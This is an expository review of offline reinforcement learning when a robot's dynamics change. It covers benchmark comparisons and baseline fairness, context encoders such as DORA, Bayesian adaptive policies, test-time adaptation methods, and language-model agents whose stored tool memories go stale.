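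The comparison contains no faults that restrict a joint, so it provides little direct evidence about a jammed ankle. It also leaves out MOBODY and TABB. Liu and Long report strong results for TABB across six environments and 16 combinations of datasets, but they used a different selection of tasks, so TABB's place in this ranking is unknown.

### Was pooled IQL a fair baseline?

The IQL scores in the table come from Yan and colleagues, who trained it on batches that were half old data and half new. They used one fixed configuration for IQL, DARA and BOSA. For STC, their own method, they tried two correction thresholds and two weights in the training loss, and reported the best result for each environment. Won and colleagues likewise picked the better of two mixtures for RIFT.

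They also ran their own version of IQL on the pooled logs and on the new logs alone, in the eight settings where the old and new logs are both of medium quality. The sums below combine these results with the published ones.

| Method | Sum of eight scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Published IQL, pooled logs | 232.4 | 29.1 |
| Published IQL, new logs only | 282.0 | 35.3 |
| Published IQL, better of the two for each task | 333.2 | 41.7 |
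| Won and colleagues' IQL, better of the two for each task | 359.5 | 44.9 |
| STC | 366.5 | 45.8 |
| RIFT, better of two mixtures for each task | 451.3 | 56.4 |

Tuned IQL scores 127.1 points higher than the published pooled IQL baseline. This reduces STC's lead over IQL from 134.1 points to 7.0, and RIFT's from 218.9 to 91.8.

The gain of 127.1 points has three parts. Ignoring the old logs on every task adds 49.6 points. Using them again on the tasks where they help adds another 51.2. The remaining 26.3 come from switching to Won and colleagues' implementation.

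This split depends on the order of the steps. The two implementations have nearly equal sums when trained on pooled logs (232.4 and 234.0) but differ more when trained on new logs only (282.0 and 312.4). Judging by the reported spread between training runs, the latter difference is a little over twice its standard error, so some of it may be chance. In either order, the choice of data accounts for at least 100 of the 127 points, and the new implementation for at most 26.

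Reporting the better of two noisy results also inflates a score slightly. If the two mixtures were equally good and each average had a standard error of 3 points, taking the higher one would add about 1.7 points. The actual differences are much larger. These are the scores of Won and colleagues' IQL with each mixture:

| Task | Pooled logs | New logs only |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, halved gravity | 10.1 | 29.8 |
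| HalfCheetah, halved gravity | 42.0 | 2.6 |
| Hopper, halved gravity | 14.1 | 52.7 |
| Walker2d, halved gravity | 30.6 | 26.7 |
| Ant, altered body | 65.5 | 76.9 |
| HalfCheetah, altered body | 22.8 | 19.0 |
| Hopper, altered body | 18.1 | 55.5 |
| Walker2d, altered body | 30.8 | 49.2 |

Under halved gravity, an engineer would lose 39 points on Hopper by pooling the old and new logs, and 39 points on HalfCheetah by discarding the old ones. The dataset sizes don't indicate which choice is better in each case, and an engineer with only logs can't run trials to find out.

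On Hopper, the published pooled IQL scores 11.2 and RIFT scores 60.4. An IQL policy trained without the old logs reaches 52.7, so the gap comes mainly from the harm done by pooling.

The same reasoning applies to all 24 settings. Each group of three settings shares the same new logs, so a policy trained only on those logs would score the same in all three, whatever the quality of the old logs. Its average over the 24 would therefore equal its average over the eight, which is 35 with the published IQL and 39 with the newer version. Both averages are higher than those of DARA, BOSA, SRPO, IGDF and OTDF, which all use a million additional transitions.

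RIFT still outscores IQL on these tasks when one fixed mixture is used for all of them. When neither method puts old transitions into the policy's training batches, RIFT's scores sum to 392.3 and IQL's to 312.4. When half of each batch is old, the sums are 280.5 and 234.0. However, about 59 points of RIFT's headline score depend on choosing the mixture by trial.

The old logs account for only part of that advantage. Won and colleagues tested a version that learned its rule for improving transitions from the new logs instead of the old ones but kept an encoder trained on both. It scored 423.8, only 27.5 points below the full method. Repeating the new transitions with the highest rewards scored 384.5. On HalfCheetah with shortened thighs, where RIFT gains most, the rule learned from new logs scored 56.7 and the one learned from old logs scored 57.9.

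A further experiment shows how much trials in the new environment can help with choosing when to stop training. To compare RIFT with DmC, a method that generates extra data with a diffusion model, Won and colleagues followed DmC's practice of reporting each run's best score at any point in training. This raised RIFT's average on the 12 gravity settings from 46.7 to 62.2. The 15.5-point increase came only from the choice of stopping point, and it is larger than RIFT's lead over STC in the main comparison.

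### How many new transitions are enough?

Won and colleagues repeated the eight-task experiment with fewer new transitions. The second column below gives the equivalent time for a robot that makes fifty decisions a second.

| New transitions | Time | IQL, better mixture | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 seconds | 32.2 | 30.7 |
| 1,000 | 20 seconds | 36.1 | 36.7 |
| 2,500 | 50 seconds | 42.1 | 49.8 |
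| 5,000 | 100 seconds | 44.9 | 56.4 |

More new data helps both methods, but RIFT gains twice as much from the tenfold increase. It falls behind at 500 transitions, perhaps because that is too little data to train its encoder well and because the lowest-reward fifth contains only 100 transitions for it to improve.

IQL with 500 new transitions and the better mixture also scores higher than pooled IQL with 5,000, which averages 29.3 in the same implementation. On these tasks, improving the mixture helped more than having ten times as many new transitions.

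Yan and colleagues raised the number of post-change transitions from 5,000 to 100,000 on four tasks. The average score rose from 21.7 to 37.0 for pooled IQL, from 32.0 to 46.2 for OTDF and from 46.2 to 59.1 for STC. OTDF needed twenty times as much post-change data to match STC's average with 5,000 transitions.

The averages combine very different results across tasks. On Walker2d with altered legs, pooled IQL rose from 31.5 to 75.6 and overtook STC, which reached 67.4. On Hopper with halved gravity, it rose only from 11.2 to 18.0, far below the 46.2 that the published IQL achieves when trained on just 5,000 new transitions and none of the old ones. Half of every batch still came from the old environment, however much new data was available. These experiments do not include a policy trained on the 100,000 new transitions alone, so they can't show when the old logs stop being useful.

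Both comparisons also omit a policy trained only on the old logs. Such a policy would show how much the first few hundred new transitions help compared with having none, which matters to anyone deciding whether to let a damaged robot take even a few steps.

Results can depend on which transitions the logs contain as well as how many. The spread in most published scores doesn't capture this, because it comes from five training runs on the same 5,000 transitions. To test the effect, Won and colleagues drew four random subsets of 4,000 transitions and repeated the procedure on each. RIFT kept its overall lead, averaging 53.6 against 44.2 for IQL, but the order reversed on both Walker2d tasks. On the task with halved gravity, using a fifth less new data raised IQL's score from 30.6 to 47.8 and lowered RIFT's from 46.5 to 37.4. Differences of a few points on a single task are therefore weak evidence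 that one method is better.

### Who recorded the new logs?

The 5,000 transitions in these experiments are probably more informative than an engineer's first 100 seconds of logs would be. To make the new logs for the walking tasks, Lyu and colleagues trained an agent from scratch by trial and error in each changed environment. They recorded the "medium" logs once the agent had reached roughly a third to a half of an expert's return. These logs therefore come from an agent that had already partly adapted through trial and error, which isn't allowed in the offline setting.

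This helps explain why IQL can do so well on the new logs alone. It imitates the better actions in its data, and those actions already suit the changed robot. After a real fault, the first logs would come from the old controller, which was not trained on the damaged robot. Lyu and colleagues also provide new logs from a policy that acts at random, and the methods they tested rarely achieved a meaningful score with those logs. The old controller's logs would presumably fall between these random logs and the ones IQL did well on.

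However, better behaviour in the new logs doesn't always help. When Won and colleagues replaced the medium logs with expert ones on the same eight tasks, RIFT's average fell from 56.4 to 42.4 and STC's from 45.8 to 41.7, leaving the two methods almost level. On HalfCheetah with shortened thighs, RIFT dropped from 57.9 to 12.3. The narrow coverage of expert logs may explain such drops. Some results also varied widely between runs. On Hopper with a smaller foot, RIFT averaged 62.4 with a standard deviation of 40.9.

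## Can an agent trained on several past dynamics recognise the current one?

An agent can often recognise its current dynamics from a few time steps of experience if its training logs include similar dynamics. Engineers can then do all the training before the change happens. Suppose they have logs from forty walking robots with ankles in varying condition. They train one policy for all forty conditions and a second network that estimates the current condition from the latest time steps. If a forty-first robot starts to limp, its policy can adjust almost at once without changing any network weights.

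Researchers call this offline meta-reinforcement learning, or offline meta-RL. The second network, a context encoder, turns a short history of states and actions into a short vector z, and the policy π(a|s,z) chooses an action from the current state and z. If the ankle reaches 60 degrees when commanded to, z should indicate a healthy joint. If it stops at 50, z should change, and the policy should switch to a gait that suits the jammed ankle.

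### Recognising the controller instead of the robot

An encoder can learn to recognise which controller produced the logs instead of the robot's dynamics. Suppose the healthy robot in the logs ran a standard controller, which commanded the ankle beyond 50 degrees on nine strides in ten, while the jammed robot ran a cautious controller, which did so on one stride in twenty. The commands alone can then distinguish the two sets of logs on most strides, so an encoder can do well in training while ignoring how the ankle moved.

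After deployment, the new policy chooses the commands, so they no longer indicate whether the joint is healthy. If the encoder first classifies the joint as healthy, the policy commands 60 degrees. The encoder associates such commands with a healthy robot, so z stays the same even though the ankle stops at 50 degrees every time. The error persists because z determines the commands, which in turn determine the next z.

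Leaving the commands out of the encoder's input would not solve the problem, because an ankle that ends at 50 degrees is a sign of a jam only if the command was higher.

### How DORA trains its encoder

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Offline Representation Learning for Fast Online Adaptation in Non-stationary Dynamics*, designed a method called DORA to deal with this problem. Its encoder should maximise

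I(Z;M) − β I(Z;A)

where Z is the encoding, M is the dynamics that produced the history, and A stands for the behaviour policy's actions. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero if they are unrelated. The objective favours encodings that identify the dynamics and penalises those that reveal the logged actions. This is an example of an information bottleneck, which keeps the information needed for a purpose and discards the rest.

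The two terms partly conflict. If each past dynamics had its own controller, an encoding that identifies the dynamics perfectly also identifies the controller. Reducing I(Z;A) to zero would then discard some useful information, so the weight β has to balance the two terms.

Neither term is practical to calculate exactly, so Zhang and colleagues derive a loss for each from a bound. The first is a contrastive loss, which pulls together encodings from the same dynamics and pushes apart those from different ones. Training keeps a running average z̄ᵢ of the encodings for each past dynamics i. For a history from dynamics i with encoding zᵢ, the loss is

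−log [ S(zᵢ, z̄ᵢ) / Σⱼ S(zᵢ, z̄ⱼ) ], with S(x,y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / α )

Suppose there are two past dynamics and α = 1. If zᵢ is at a squared distance of 0.1 from its own average and 2 from the other, the similarities are 0.90 and 0.14, and the loss is 0.14. If zᵢ lies halfway between the two averages, the loss is 0.69.

The second is a debiasing loss. The encoder outputs a probability distribution over z, and the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its outputs with and without the latest step:

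D( p(z | history up to step t) ‖ p(z | history up to step t−1) )

Each step adds a command, which depends on the behaviour policy, and the state that followed. The loss discourages the encoder from changing z in response to the command, but also in response to the new state, which is the actual evidence about the dynamics. The contrastive loss has to counteract this second effect. Zhang and colleagues found that returns fell when β was too large or too small.

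The encoder is a recurrent network that processes the last eight steps, and z is only two numbers. Once trained, the encoder computes a z for every logged transition. CQL, the conservative algorithm described earlier, then trains the policy and the Q network on states with z attached. During deployment, the encoder updates z at every step using only states and actions, so it needs no rewards.

For a robot that makes fifty decisions a second, an eight-step window lasts 0.16 seconds. That is long enough to detect a change in gravity, which affects every movement. But an ankle jam at 50 degrees has an effect only when the ankle bends that far, so the window may contain no sign of it for most of each stride. Zhang and colleagues found little difference between windows of 4, 8 and 16 steps, but they varied only gravity, joint damping and torso mass.

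### How well DORA adapts in simulation

The tests used a pendulum and the HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d robots, all simulated in the MuJoCo physics simulator. For each of six tasks, Zhang and colleagues created ten training environments by multiplying one physical quantity by a factor between 0.54 and 1.84. They trained a separate agent in each environment and used its experience as the logs. Each environment's log contained 200,000 transitions, or 40,000 for the pendulum.

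In the hardest test, the factor changed every 50 steps, without warning, and could be anywhere from 0.48 to 2.07. No method could collect data in the new dynamics beforehand. The table compares DORA with the two strongest alternatives. Offline ESCP is a version of an online method for sudden changes, and CORRO is another contrastive encoder. A score of 0 is the lowest return in the training logs and 100 is the highest, so these scores aren't comparable with those in the previous section.

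| Task | DORA, fixed dynamics | DORA, changing | Offline ESCP, changing | CORRO, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, gravity | 86.3 | 71.6 | 65.4 | 54.1 |
| Double pendulum, gravity | 100.1 | 97.1 | 85.9 | 69.7 |
| Walker2d, gravity | 66.9 | 40.5 | 27.3 | 33.6 |
| Hopper, gravity | 74.7 | 49.7 | 54.3 | 53.3 |
| HalfCheetah, damping | 97.9 | 91.8 | 80.7 | 52.4 |
| HalfCheetah, torso mass | 61.6 | 60.1 | 54.0 | 45.6 |

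DORA averages 68.5 when the dynamics change, compared with 61.3 for offline ESCP, 51.4 for CORRO, 29.5 for FOCAL and 19.9 for Prompt-DT. Its results varied between the five training runs, with standard deviations of 8 to 24 points, so its lead on any single task is uncertain. Its first place on five of the six tasks is more convincing.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the encoder had learned to recognise policies instead of dynamics. They trained several policies to imitate different behaviour policies and ran each in five unfamiliar dynamics. The encodings grouped by dynamics and not by policy, as they should. In a plot of a single run, the encoding z followed almost every change in dynamics, while the encoding from offline ESCP barely changed.

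The logs were favourable because, like the new logs in ODRL, they came from agents that had already adapted to each environment by trial and error. They were also grouped by dynamics, which the contrastive loss requires. Grouping logs by robot would not be enough for forty ageing robots, because an ankle may have worn considerably between a robot's first log and its last.

### Methods since 2024

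Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no offline method that could learn an effective adaptive policy for non-stationary dynamics. Later work solves part of this problem, mostly for dynamics that differ between episodes or datasets but stay fixed within an episode.

*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) begins with an agent that learns from logs without rewards and receives its task only at deployment. The agent predicts which states each course of action will lead to. If the logs come from several dynamics, it averages these predictions. In a building where the open door changes between episodes, it may head for a point between two doors, which is wrong in every layout.

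The Belief-FB method adds a context encoder so that the predictions can differ between dynamics. A variant, Rotation-FB, also assigns each dynamics its own region in the space of policies. The encoder doesn't need labels showing which episodes share the same dynamics. In experiments that included a simulated ant in varying wind, the two methods achieved up to twice the return of the alternatives and also worked in unseen settings.

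However, the encoder needs a short history from an exploratory policy in the new environment, and a damaged robot may not be free to explore. The encoder also ignores the order of transitions, so if the dynamics change halfway through the history, it can't identify which half is current.

*Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares methods on logs from three different dynamics. Ordinary offline algorithms, including CQL, did worse than MAPLE, whose policy adapts to the dynamics it encounters. Adding a preference for states reachable under all the dynamics improved MAPLE further. MAPLE dates from 2021, so there were already adaptive policies trained offline before DORA. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its encoder differently, by using z to help predict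 later states in a compressed form.

### The Bayesian case for policies that adapt

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, argue that a policy should adapt even if all its logs come from one environment that never changes. Logs seldom cover every action in every state, so many different environments could have produced them. Given a prior belief P(M) about which environments are likely, the logs D lead to an updated belief, the posterior:

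P(M|D) ∝ P(M) × P(D|M)

The best policy on average maximises the expected return over this posterior, E[J_M(π)]. The agent doesn't know which M it is in, but each new transition changes how likely the candidates are. The best action therefore depends on the history as well as the current state. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy without memory, however cautious, can do far worse than one that adapts.

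In one of their examples, an agent must leave a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked. An image shows which door it is, but the agent has learned to interpret such images from limited data. Suppose it gives the doors probabilities of 70, 20, 7 and 3 per cent. A policy that always tries the likeliest door gets out 70 per cent of the time and otherwise pushes at a locked door until the episode ends. A policy that remembers its failures moves on to the next door. It always gets out if it has time, after an average of

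0.70 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.07 × 3 + 0.03 × 4 = 1.43 attempts

Their algorithm, APE-V, represents the posterior with several value functions, each for one possible environment. All have equal weight at the start of an episode. After each step, the algorithm multiplies each weight by exp(−e²), where e is that function's Bellman error on the new transition, and rescales the weights to sum to one. The policy then chooses actions with a high weighted average value. If one of two functions has no error and the other has an error of 1 at every step, the first function's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.73 after one step and 0.95 after three.

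APE-V's benefit depended on how much useful uncertainty the logs left. With data from 200 training mazes, it solved 31 per cent of new ones, compared with 23 per cent for a conservative policy. With 1,000 mazes, the figures were 79 and 75 per cent. The gains were small on standard walking tasks, probably because, as Ghosh and colleagues suggest, those logs rarely leave several clearly different possibilities open. The Bellman error includes the reward, so this version can't adapt on a robot that receives no rewards once deployed.

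Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) took the Bayesian approach further in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. They trained an agent with memory on a range of plausible models of the environment and did not penalise unfamiliar actions. The agent was competitive with leading conservative methods and achieved the best results to date on seven datasets.

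In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that if a policy will keep improving after deployment, offline training should prepare it to do so through memory, exploration and self-correction. Conservative training can make a policy very unlikely to choose an action just because the logs lack it, so the agent may never discover that the action works. For a damaged robot, memory and self-correction are easier to accept than exploration, since they can use the results of ordinary work. Ni, Jain and colleagues maintain that an adaptive policy can still avoid risks.

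The Bayesian argument alone doesn't prepare an agent for a jammed ankle. Thousands of logged commands from a healthy robot leave almost no doubt that a command of 60 degrees moves the ankle to 60 degrees, so the posterior gives a jam almost no probability. Engineers have to raise that probability, either with logs from damaged robots or with a prior that allows joints to fail after the logs end.

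### When a long history becomes misleading

Engineers can feed the history, usually with its rewards, directly into a large sequence model that chooses the next action, instead of first compressing recent experience into a small vector. This is called in-context reinforcement learning, and again the weights stay fixed during deployment. Run and Ding describe several ways to train such a model. In algorithm distillation, the model learns to predict the actions of other agents as they progress from early failures to competent behaviour. If this works, the model improves in the same way on a new task. A decision-pretrained transformer learns from many tasks to choose a good action in a given state after seeing examples from the same task.

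Run and Ding point out that more history normally means more evidence about one fixed task, but this stops being true when the environment changes. Their test of whether a piece of history c is still valid is its effect on decisions:

ν(c) = E[ Q(s,a | history with c) − Q(s,a | history without c) ]

A negative value means that the agent would do better without it. Age alone doesn't settle the matter, since old conditions can return.

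The delivery robot from the two-route example shows how a long history can delay recognition. It has made 1,000 trips on route A with a success rate of 0.9, and it knows that route B succeeds 70 per cent of the time. A's rate then drops to 0.3. Suppose the robot switches to B once its average success on A falls below 0.7. If it averages over its whole history, it switches after n further trips, where

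(900 + 0.3n) / (1,000 + n) < 0.7, so n > 500

A shorter memory leads to a much faster switch, but it also makes the robot more likely to leave A because of bad luck:

| Trips on A in the average | New trips before switching | Deliveries lost by staying on A | Chance of a false alarm at a given moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 501 | 200 | Practically none |
| Last 20 | 7 | 3 | 0.2% |
| Last 5 | 2 | 1 | 8% |

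The number of trips before switching is an estimate based on average luck. A false alarm can also last a long time, because a robot that has moved to B collects no new evidence about A.

A trained sequence model could learn to discount old evidence after a series of surprising failures instead of taking a plain average, but only if its training includes such cases. Run and Ding warn that a model trained on histories from stable tasks may learn to keep trusting old behaviour that earned high returns. They suggest training on histories that mix evidence from before and after a change, and testing agents with deliberately outdated histories.

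### Language-model agents with outdated memories

Language-model agents carry out tasks by calling software tools, and many keep records of calls that worked. When a tool changes, the same call has a different effect, just as the same command moves a robot differently once its ankle jams. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this schema drift and notes that agents' memory systems rarely check whether stored calls are still valid.

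*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with a simulated calendar, task list and mail client. Each service had two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar stored an event's participants in a field called "attendees" and the other in "guests". An agent completed a task on one version, then received a similar task on either the same version or the other. The service accepted outdated calls without an error message but ignored unknown fields, so an event could end up with no participants.

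In the first set of tests, the documentation gave the permitted range of a value but not its meaning, for example whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. Agents without experience succeeded in 63 per cent of tasks. Valid experience raised this to 100 per cent, and outdated experience lowered it to 23 per cent. When the documentation was complete, agents without experience succeeded in 88 to 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the type of change. Agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26 to 49 per cent.

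Experienced agents had largely stopped checking the documentation. At most 6 per cent of their runs searched it before the first call that changed anything. In tasks that relied on information from earlier ones, success after a change fell with experience, from 46 per cent with one earlier task to 33 per cent with three and 26 per cent with ten. The long history of deliveries on route A has a similar effect, although Xu and colleagues have not established why the agents stop checking.

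A notice that the service had changed raised success only from 46 to 50 per cent. Telling agents to check the stored result and correct any mismatch helped much more. Success then reached 91 per cent with complete documentation and 69 per cent with incomplete, but the agents needed more than twice as many model calls as agents with valid experience. An agent that had missed the change could discover its mistake from the stored event, but not from the calendar's reply, which was the same for correct and outdated calls.

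The services in this experiment were small and artificial. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) tested a real change by moving 180 tasks from version 15 of GitLab, a website for managing software projects, to later versions. On version 18, one agent completed 88 tasks without stored memories but only 62 with memories from version 15. Another agent completed 90 without memories and 70 with them. When starting afresh, every method did better on version 18 than on version 15, so the newer site was not harder in itself.

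Their own system completed 111 tasks with the old memories and 110 without them. It stores each step of a procedure as both code and a plain-language description, with checks to run before and after the step. If the code fails a check, the agent falls back on the description, such as "Open the project's list of issues", which can remain valid after the button has moved.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new evidence contradicts a stored fact about a user. The models often accepted outdated assumptions in questions and had trouble recognising that one change in the user's situation should invalidate related memories.

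### Dynamics unlike any in the logs

An encoder can only recognise conditions that resemble those in its training logs. Zhang and colleagues tested DORA only just outside its training range, with factors of 0.48 to 0.54 and 1.84 to 2.07, and it again did best on five of six tasks. The ODRL benchmark includes much larger changes, with gravity at a tenth of normal and at five times normal. Bobrin and colleagues' theoretical guarantee also assumes that the training data cover the situations that arise in the new environment.

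An unfamiliar kind of fault is harder still. Suppose the training logs come from healthy robots carrying different loads, so the encoder has learned that a slowly rising leg means a heavy load. If a motor loses half its strength, the leg also rises slowly, so z indicates a heavy load. The policy switches to the gait for heavy loads, which may happen to suit a weak motor or may require more force than the motor can now produce.

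DORA's encoder gives no warning in such a case, because it outputs two numbers for any history. A separate model that predicts the next state from s, a and z could provide one. If its predictions stay wrong for every z, the current dynamics are probably unlike any in the logs, and the robot could stop or switch to a slow, cautious gait. The warning would come only after the fault had affected the robot's movements, and it would not show which gait suits the new condition.

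## Can a deployed policy correct itself without rewards or exploration?

A deployed policy can often correct itself without rewards or exploration if the change affects the agent's ordinary actions and the agent can measure their results. If a robot commands its ankle to 60 degrees and the joint stops at 50, the difference is evidence of a fault, even without a reward or a planned trial. Test-time adaptation uses such differences between predicted and observed outcomes to adjust part of a trained system while it runs. Methods published between September and November 2026 have raised performance considerably this way, mostly in simulation.

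Correcting a policy during deployment relaxes the condition that the agent learns only from logs. The agent collects data as it acts in the changed environment, and each correction affects the actions that produce the next data. The agent doesn't explore deliberately, but someone has to accept that an unadapted policy will run on the changed machine for a while. That is reasonable for an arm that packs groceries, where a failed attempt leaves a box on the table, or for a rover that has to keep working where nobody can reach it. It is a poor fit for a robot that could break on its first wrong step. It also conflicts with a rule that every controller must be tested before it runs, unless engineers can test the whole range of possible corrections in advance.

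### Adjusting a single vector

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, present SCOUT, which keeps every network weight fixed after training and adjusts only one vector q, called the belief. A policy uses q and the current observation to choose an action. A dynamics model f uses the same q to predict the outcome, and an encoder E compresses the observed outcome so that the two are easy to compare. After T attempts at a task, the loss is

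L(q) = (1/T) Σ ‖ f(q, aₜ, oₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁) ‖²

where oₜ and oₜ₊₁ are the observations before and after action aₜ. A few steps of gradient descent, q ← q − α∇L(q), fit q to the outcomes so far. Because the policy also depends on q, its next action changes too.

A vector q that predicts outcomes well may not lead to good actions, so SCOUT is trained to choose good actions after q has been adapted. In simulations with varied hidden properties, the training procedure adapts q to a history of attempts, including failures, and then measures how well the policy imitates the correct next action. It adjusts the network weights and the starting value of q to improve that imitation. SCOUT therefore needs training data from a range of dynamics, as a context encoder does, and a simulator that can supply correct actions.

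One test used simulated doors that look the same when closed but open by pushing or pulling, on the left or the right. The robot had 20 steps to open each door fully. The policy succeeded 61 per cent of the time without adaptation and 68 per cent with a network that processed the history in a single pass, much as a context encoder would. SCOUT reached 83 per cent with one gradient step per update and 97 per cent with five. Taking five steps took about 0.05 seconds.

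The advantage was smaller when the robot had to lift a bar with a hidden centre of mass. SCOUT needed 2.8 attempts on average, the single-pass network 3.4 and the unadapted policy 5.0. On a real arm, after training only in simulation, SCOUT reduced the average from 3.3 attempts to 2.2 for lifting a bar and from 5.6 to 2.9 for pushing one. Each method had 30 trials on each task.

Li and colleagues also left two of the five ranges of each hidden property out of training. For a sliding brick with unknown friction, the average number of attempts rose only from 3.1 in the trained ranges to 3.4 in the others. For lifting the bar, the average doubled from 2.3 to 4.6, close to the result without adaptation. Gradient descent can therefore adjust q to unfamiliar dynamics, but sometimes only slightly, even when those dynamics lie between values used in training.

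Another experiment by Li and colleagues comes close to adaptation from logs. They fitted q to three failed attempts to open one door, then used it without further updates on a different door that opens the same way. On average, 91 per cent of the policy's 100 most heavily weighted candidate actions were in the right direction, compared with 26 per cent without adaptation. The update needs only recorded observations and actions, so an engineer could run it on a log. But the log has to contain informative failures, and the method suits tasks in which a failed attempt does little harm.

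### Retraining the model behind a planner

Some agents plan with a world model, a network that predicts how observations will change after an action, instead of following a fixed policy. *JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adapts a latent world model, which predicts compressed observations rather than images. An encoder turns each camera image into a vector z, and a predictor F estimates the next z from recent vectors and actions. A third network, trained before deployment, estimates the task score from z. The planner samples 256 action sequences, simulates them with F, and samples again around the best ones. After six rounds, it executes the first five actions of its chosen sequence and plans again.

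When the dynamics change, F gives wrong predictions and the planner may prefer the wrong sequence. JEPA-TTT updates only the weights θ of F, with the loss

L(θ) = average of ‖ ẑ − z ‖²

where ẑ is the predicted vector and z the one that the frozen encoder computes from the next image. The training examples come from everything the agent has done since the change. No rewards are necessary because the network that scores predicted states stays as it was. This assumes that the change has altered neither the appearance of the scene nor the task.

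The researchers tested two changes in each of four simulated tasks. Most changes remap the commands, for instance by rotating each movement 90 degrees or swapping the axes and adding a delay. One leaves the commands alone but makes a block the agent pushes move at right angles to its usual direction. Over 500 episodes, the average score rose from 0.267 to 0.678 on a scale from 0 to 1, and prediction error fell by 83 per cent. The 0.678 is based on the best of ten evaluations for each change. The average score over the whole adaptation period was 0.571. PPO, which received the true rewards, reached only 0.307 at its best.

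Five hundred episodes amount to 25,000 steps in three of the tasks and 150,000 in the block-pushing task. For a robot that makes 50 decisions a second, that is 8 minutes for each of the first three tasks and 50 minutes for block-pushing, far more than the 100 seconds of post-change logs common in off-dynamics research. The predictor also has to keep its updates between episodes. In a separate comparison, the best score was 0.729 when it did and 0.289 when it returned to its original weights each time.

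Zhang, Ye and colleagues also continued training when nothing had changed. The score on a two-jointed arm fell from 0.9995 to 0.952, so updates can harm a model that is already good. On block pushing, where the original model was poor, the score rose from 0.268 to 0.360. After adapting to the two changes, that model scored 0.490 and 0.619, both well above the original 0.268, so some of the improvement probably comes from extra practice at the task rather than from correcting the dynamics. The experiments include no second change and no return to the original dynamics, so they do not show whether the model forgets how the undamaged machine behaved.

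### Correcting the commands of a frozen policy

Large pretrained robot policies choose movements from camera images and a written instruction. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves such a policy and its planned movements unchanged and corrects only the commands that carry them out.

Suppose a weakened arm makes only half of each commanded movement. An inverse model, trained on the original robot, observes the movement and estimates the command ν that the original robot would have needed to produce it. If the robot sent a command of x = 10 and moved half as far as it should, ν is 5. Every step provides such a pair without a reward. For each direction of movement, RoboAda then compares three hypotheses:

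- Nothing has changed, so ν = x.
- The robot scales and shifts every command, so ν = ax + b.
- The shift b also depends on the robot's state, as when a load appears only after the gripper closes.

RoboAda fits a and b by Bayesian linear regression, with less weight on older pairs, so it takes no gradient steps during deployment. Before using a new pair for fitting, RoboAda has each hypothesis predict ν. It adds the log-probability each hypothesis gave the actual value to that hypothesis's score, and the scores determine the weights w. A flexible hypothesis therefore can't gain weight by fitting noise after the value is known.

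The next command minimises the expected squared difference between the planned movement p and the actual one. If b is zero and the fitted values of a are certain, the command is

x = p × Σ wₘaₘ / Σ wₘaₘ²

where m runs over the hypotheses. For a planned movement of 10, equal weights on "nothing has changed" and a = 0.5 give a command of 12. If the weight on a = 0.5 rises to 0.9, the command is 16.9, and with full weight it is 20. The correction thus grows with the evidence.

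The tests used LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, with eleven changes to the robot's dynamics. These included weaker commands, delays, a softer controller, weakened joints and a hidden 35-newton load. The inverse model and the settings for the regression came from 1,200 runs of the original robot. The average success rate across five frozen policies rose from 27.8 to 62.9 per cent.

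The researchers also reimplemented seven other adaptation methods around Cosmos Policy, one of the five. The table shows some of the results on seven of the changes.

| Method | Success after a change | Success with no change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 33.0% | 95.0% |
| History encoder | 44.8% | 90.0% |
| JEPA-TTT, reimplemented | 45.5% | 86.3% |
| ALRA (adjusts a scale and shift by gradient steps) | 46.8% | 95.0% |
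| GrBAL (updates a meta-learned dynamics model) | 52.3% | 81.3% |
| RoboAda | 69.6% | 95.0% |

In four further sets of starting positions, RoboAda succeeded in 70.0 to 73.4 per cent of episodes and GrBAL, the best alternative each time, in 52.1 to 56.8 per cent. RoboAda also did best on three other policies. Every method received the same estimates of ν, but none of the alternatives was designed for this kind of policy. JEPA-TTT in particular ran without its planner, using only its way of updating a network, so its 45.5 per cent is little evidence of how well the original method works. GrBAL did better than RoboAda, by 62.5 to 55.0 per cent, when the joints had both extra friction and errors in gravity compensation.

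Keeping several hypotheses matters mainly when there is no systematic change to correct. Under the eleven changes, the scale-and-shift hypothesis alone matched the full method's success rate of 75.6 per cent. But when the researchers added random disturbances to the commands, using that hypothesis alone lowered success from 58.9 to 50.9 per cent because it fitted the noise, while the full method raised success to 62.8 per cent.

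RoboAda assumes that the planned movement is still right and, like STC, that some command can still produce it. If the jammed ankle moved less than planned, RoboAda would probably send stronger commands and press the joint harder against the stop. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, and they note that it has no stability guarantee.

### Relying on an old value estimate

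Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, don't compare predicted and observed outcomes at all. Their method, TEMPO, keeps the Q network from training and updates the policy's weights θ so that its actions receive higher values on recent observations o:

L(θ) = −average of [ Q(o, π(o)) + λH ]

The network predicts a range of possible returns, and H measures how spread out they are. TEMPO also favours observations with low predicted values, where the robot is presumably in difficulty.

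This ought to be risky, because the Q network learned its values under the old dynamics. The λH term also favours actions with uncertain values, and conservative offline methods avoid such actions. Alfarra and colleagues include the term to keep the policy away from overconfident estimates, and in their simulations it worked better than maximising Q alone.

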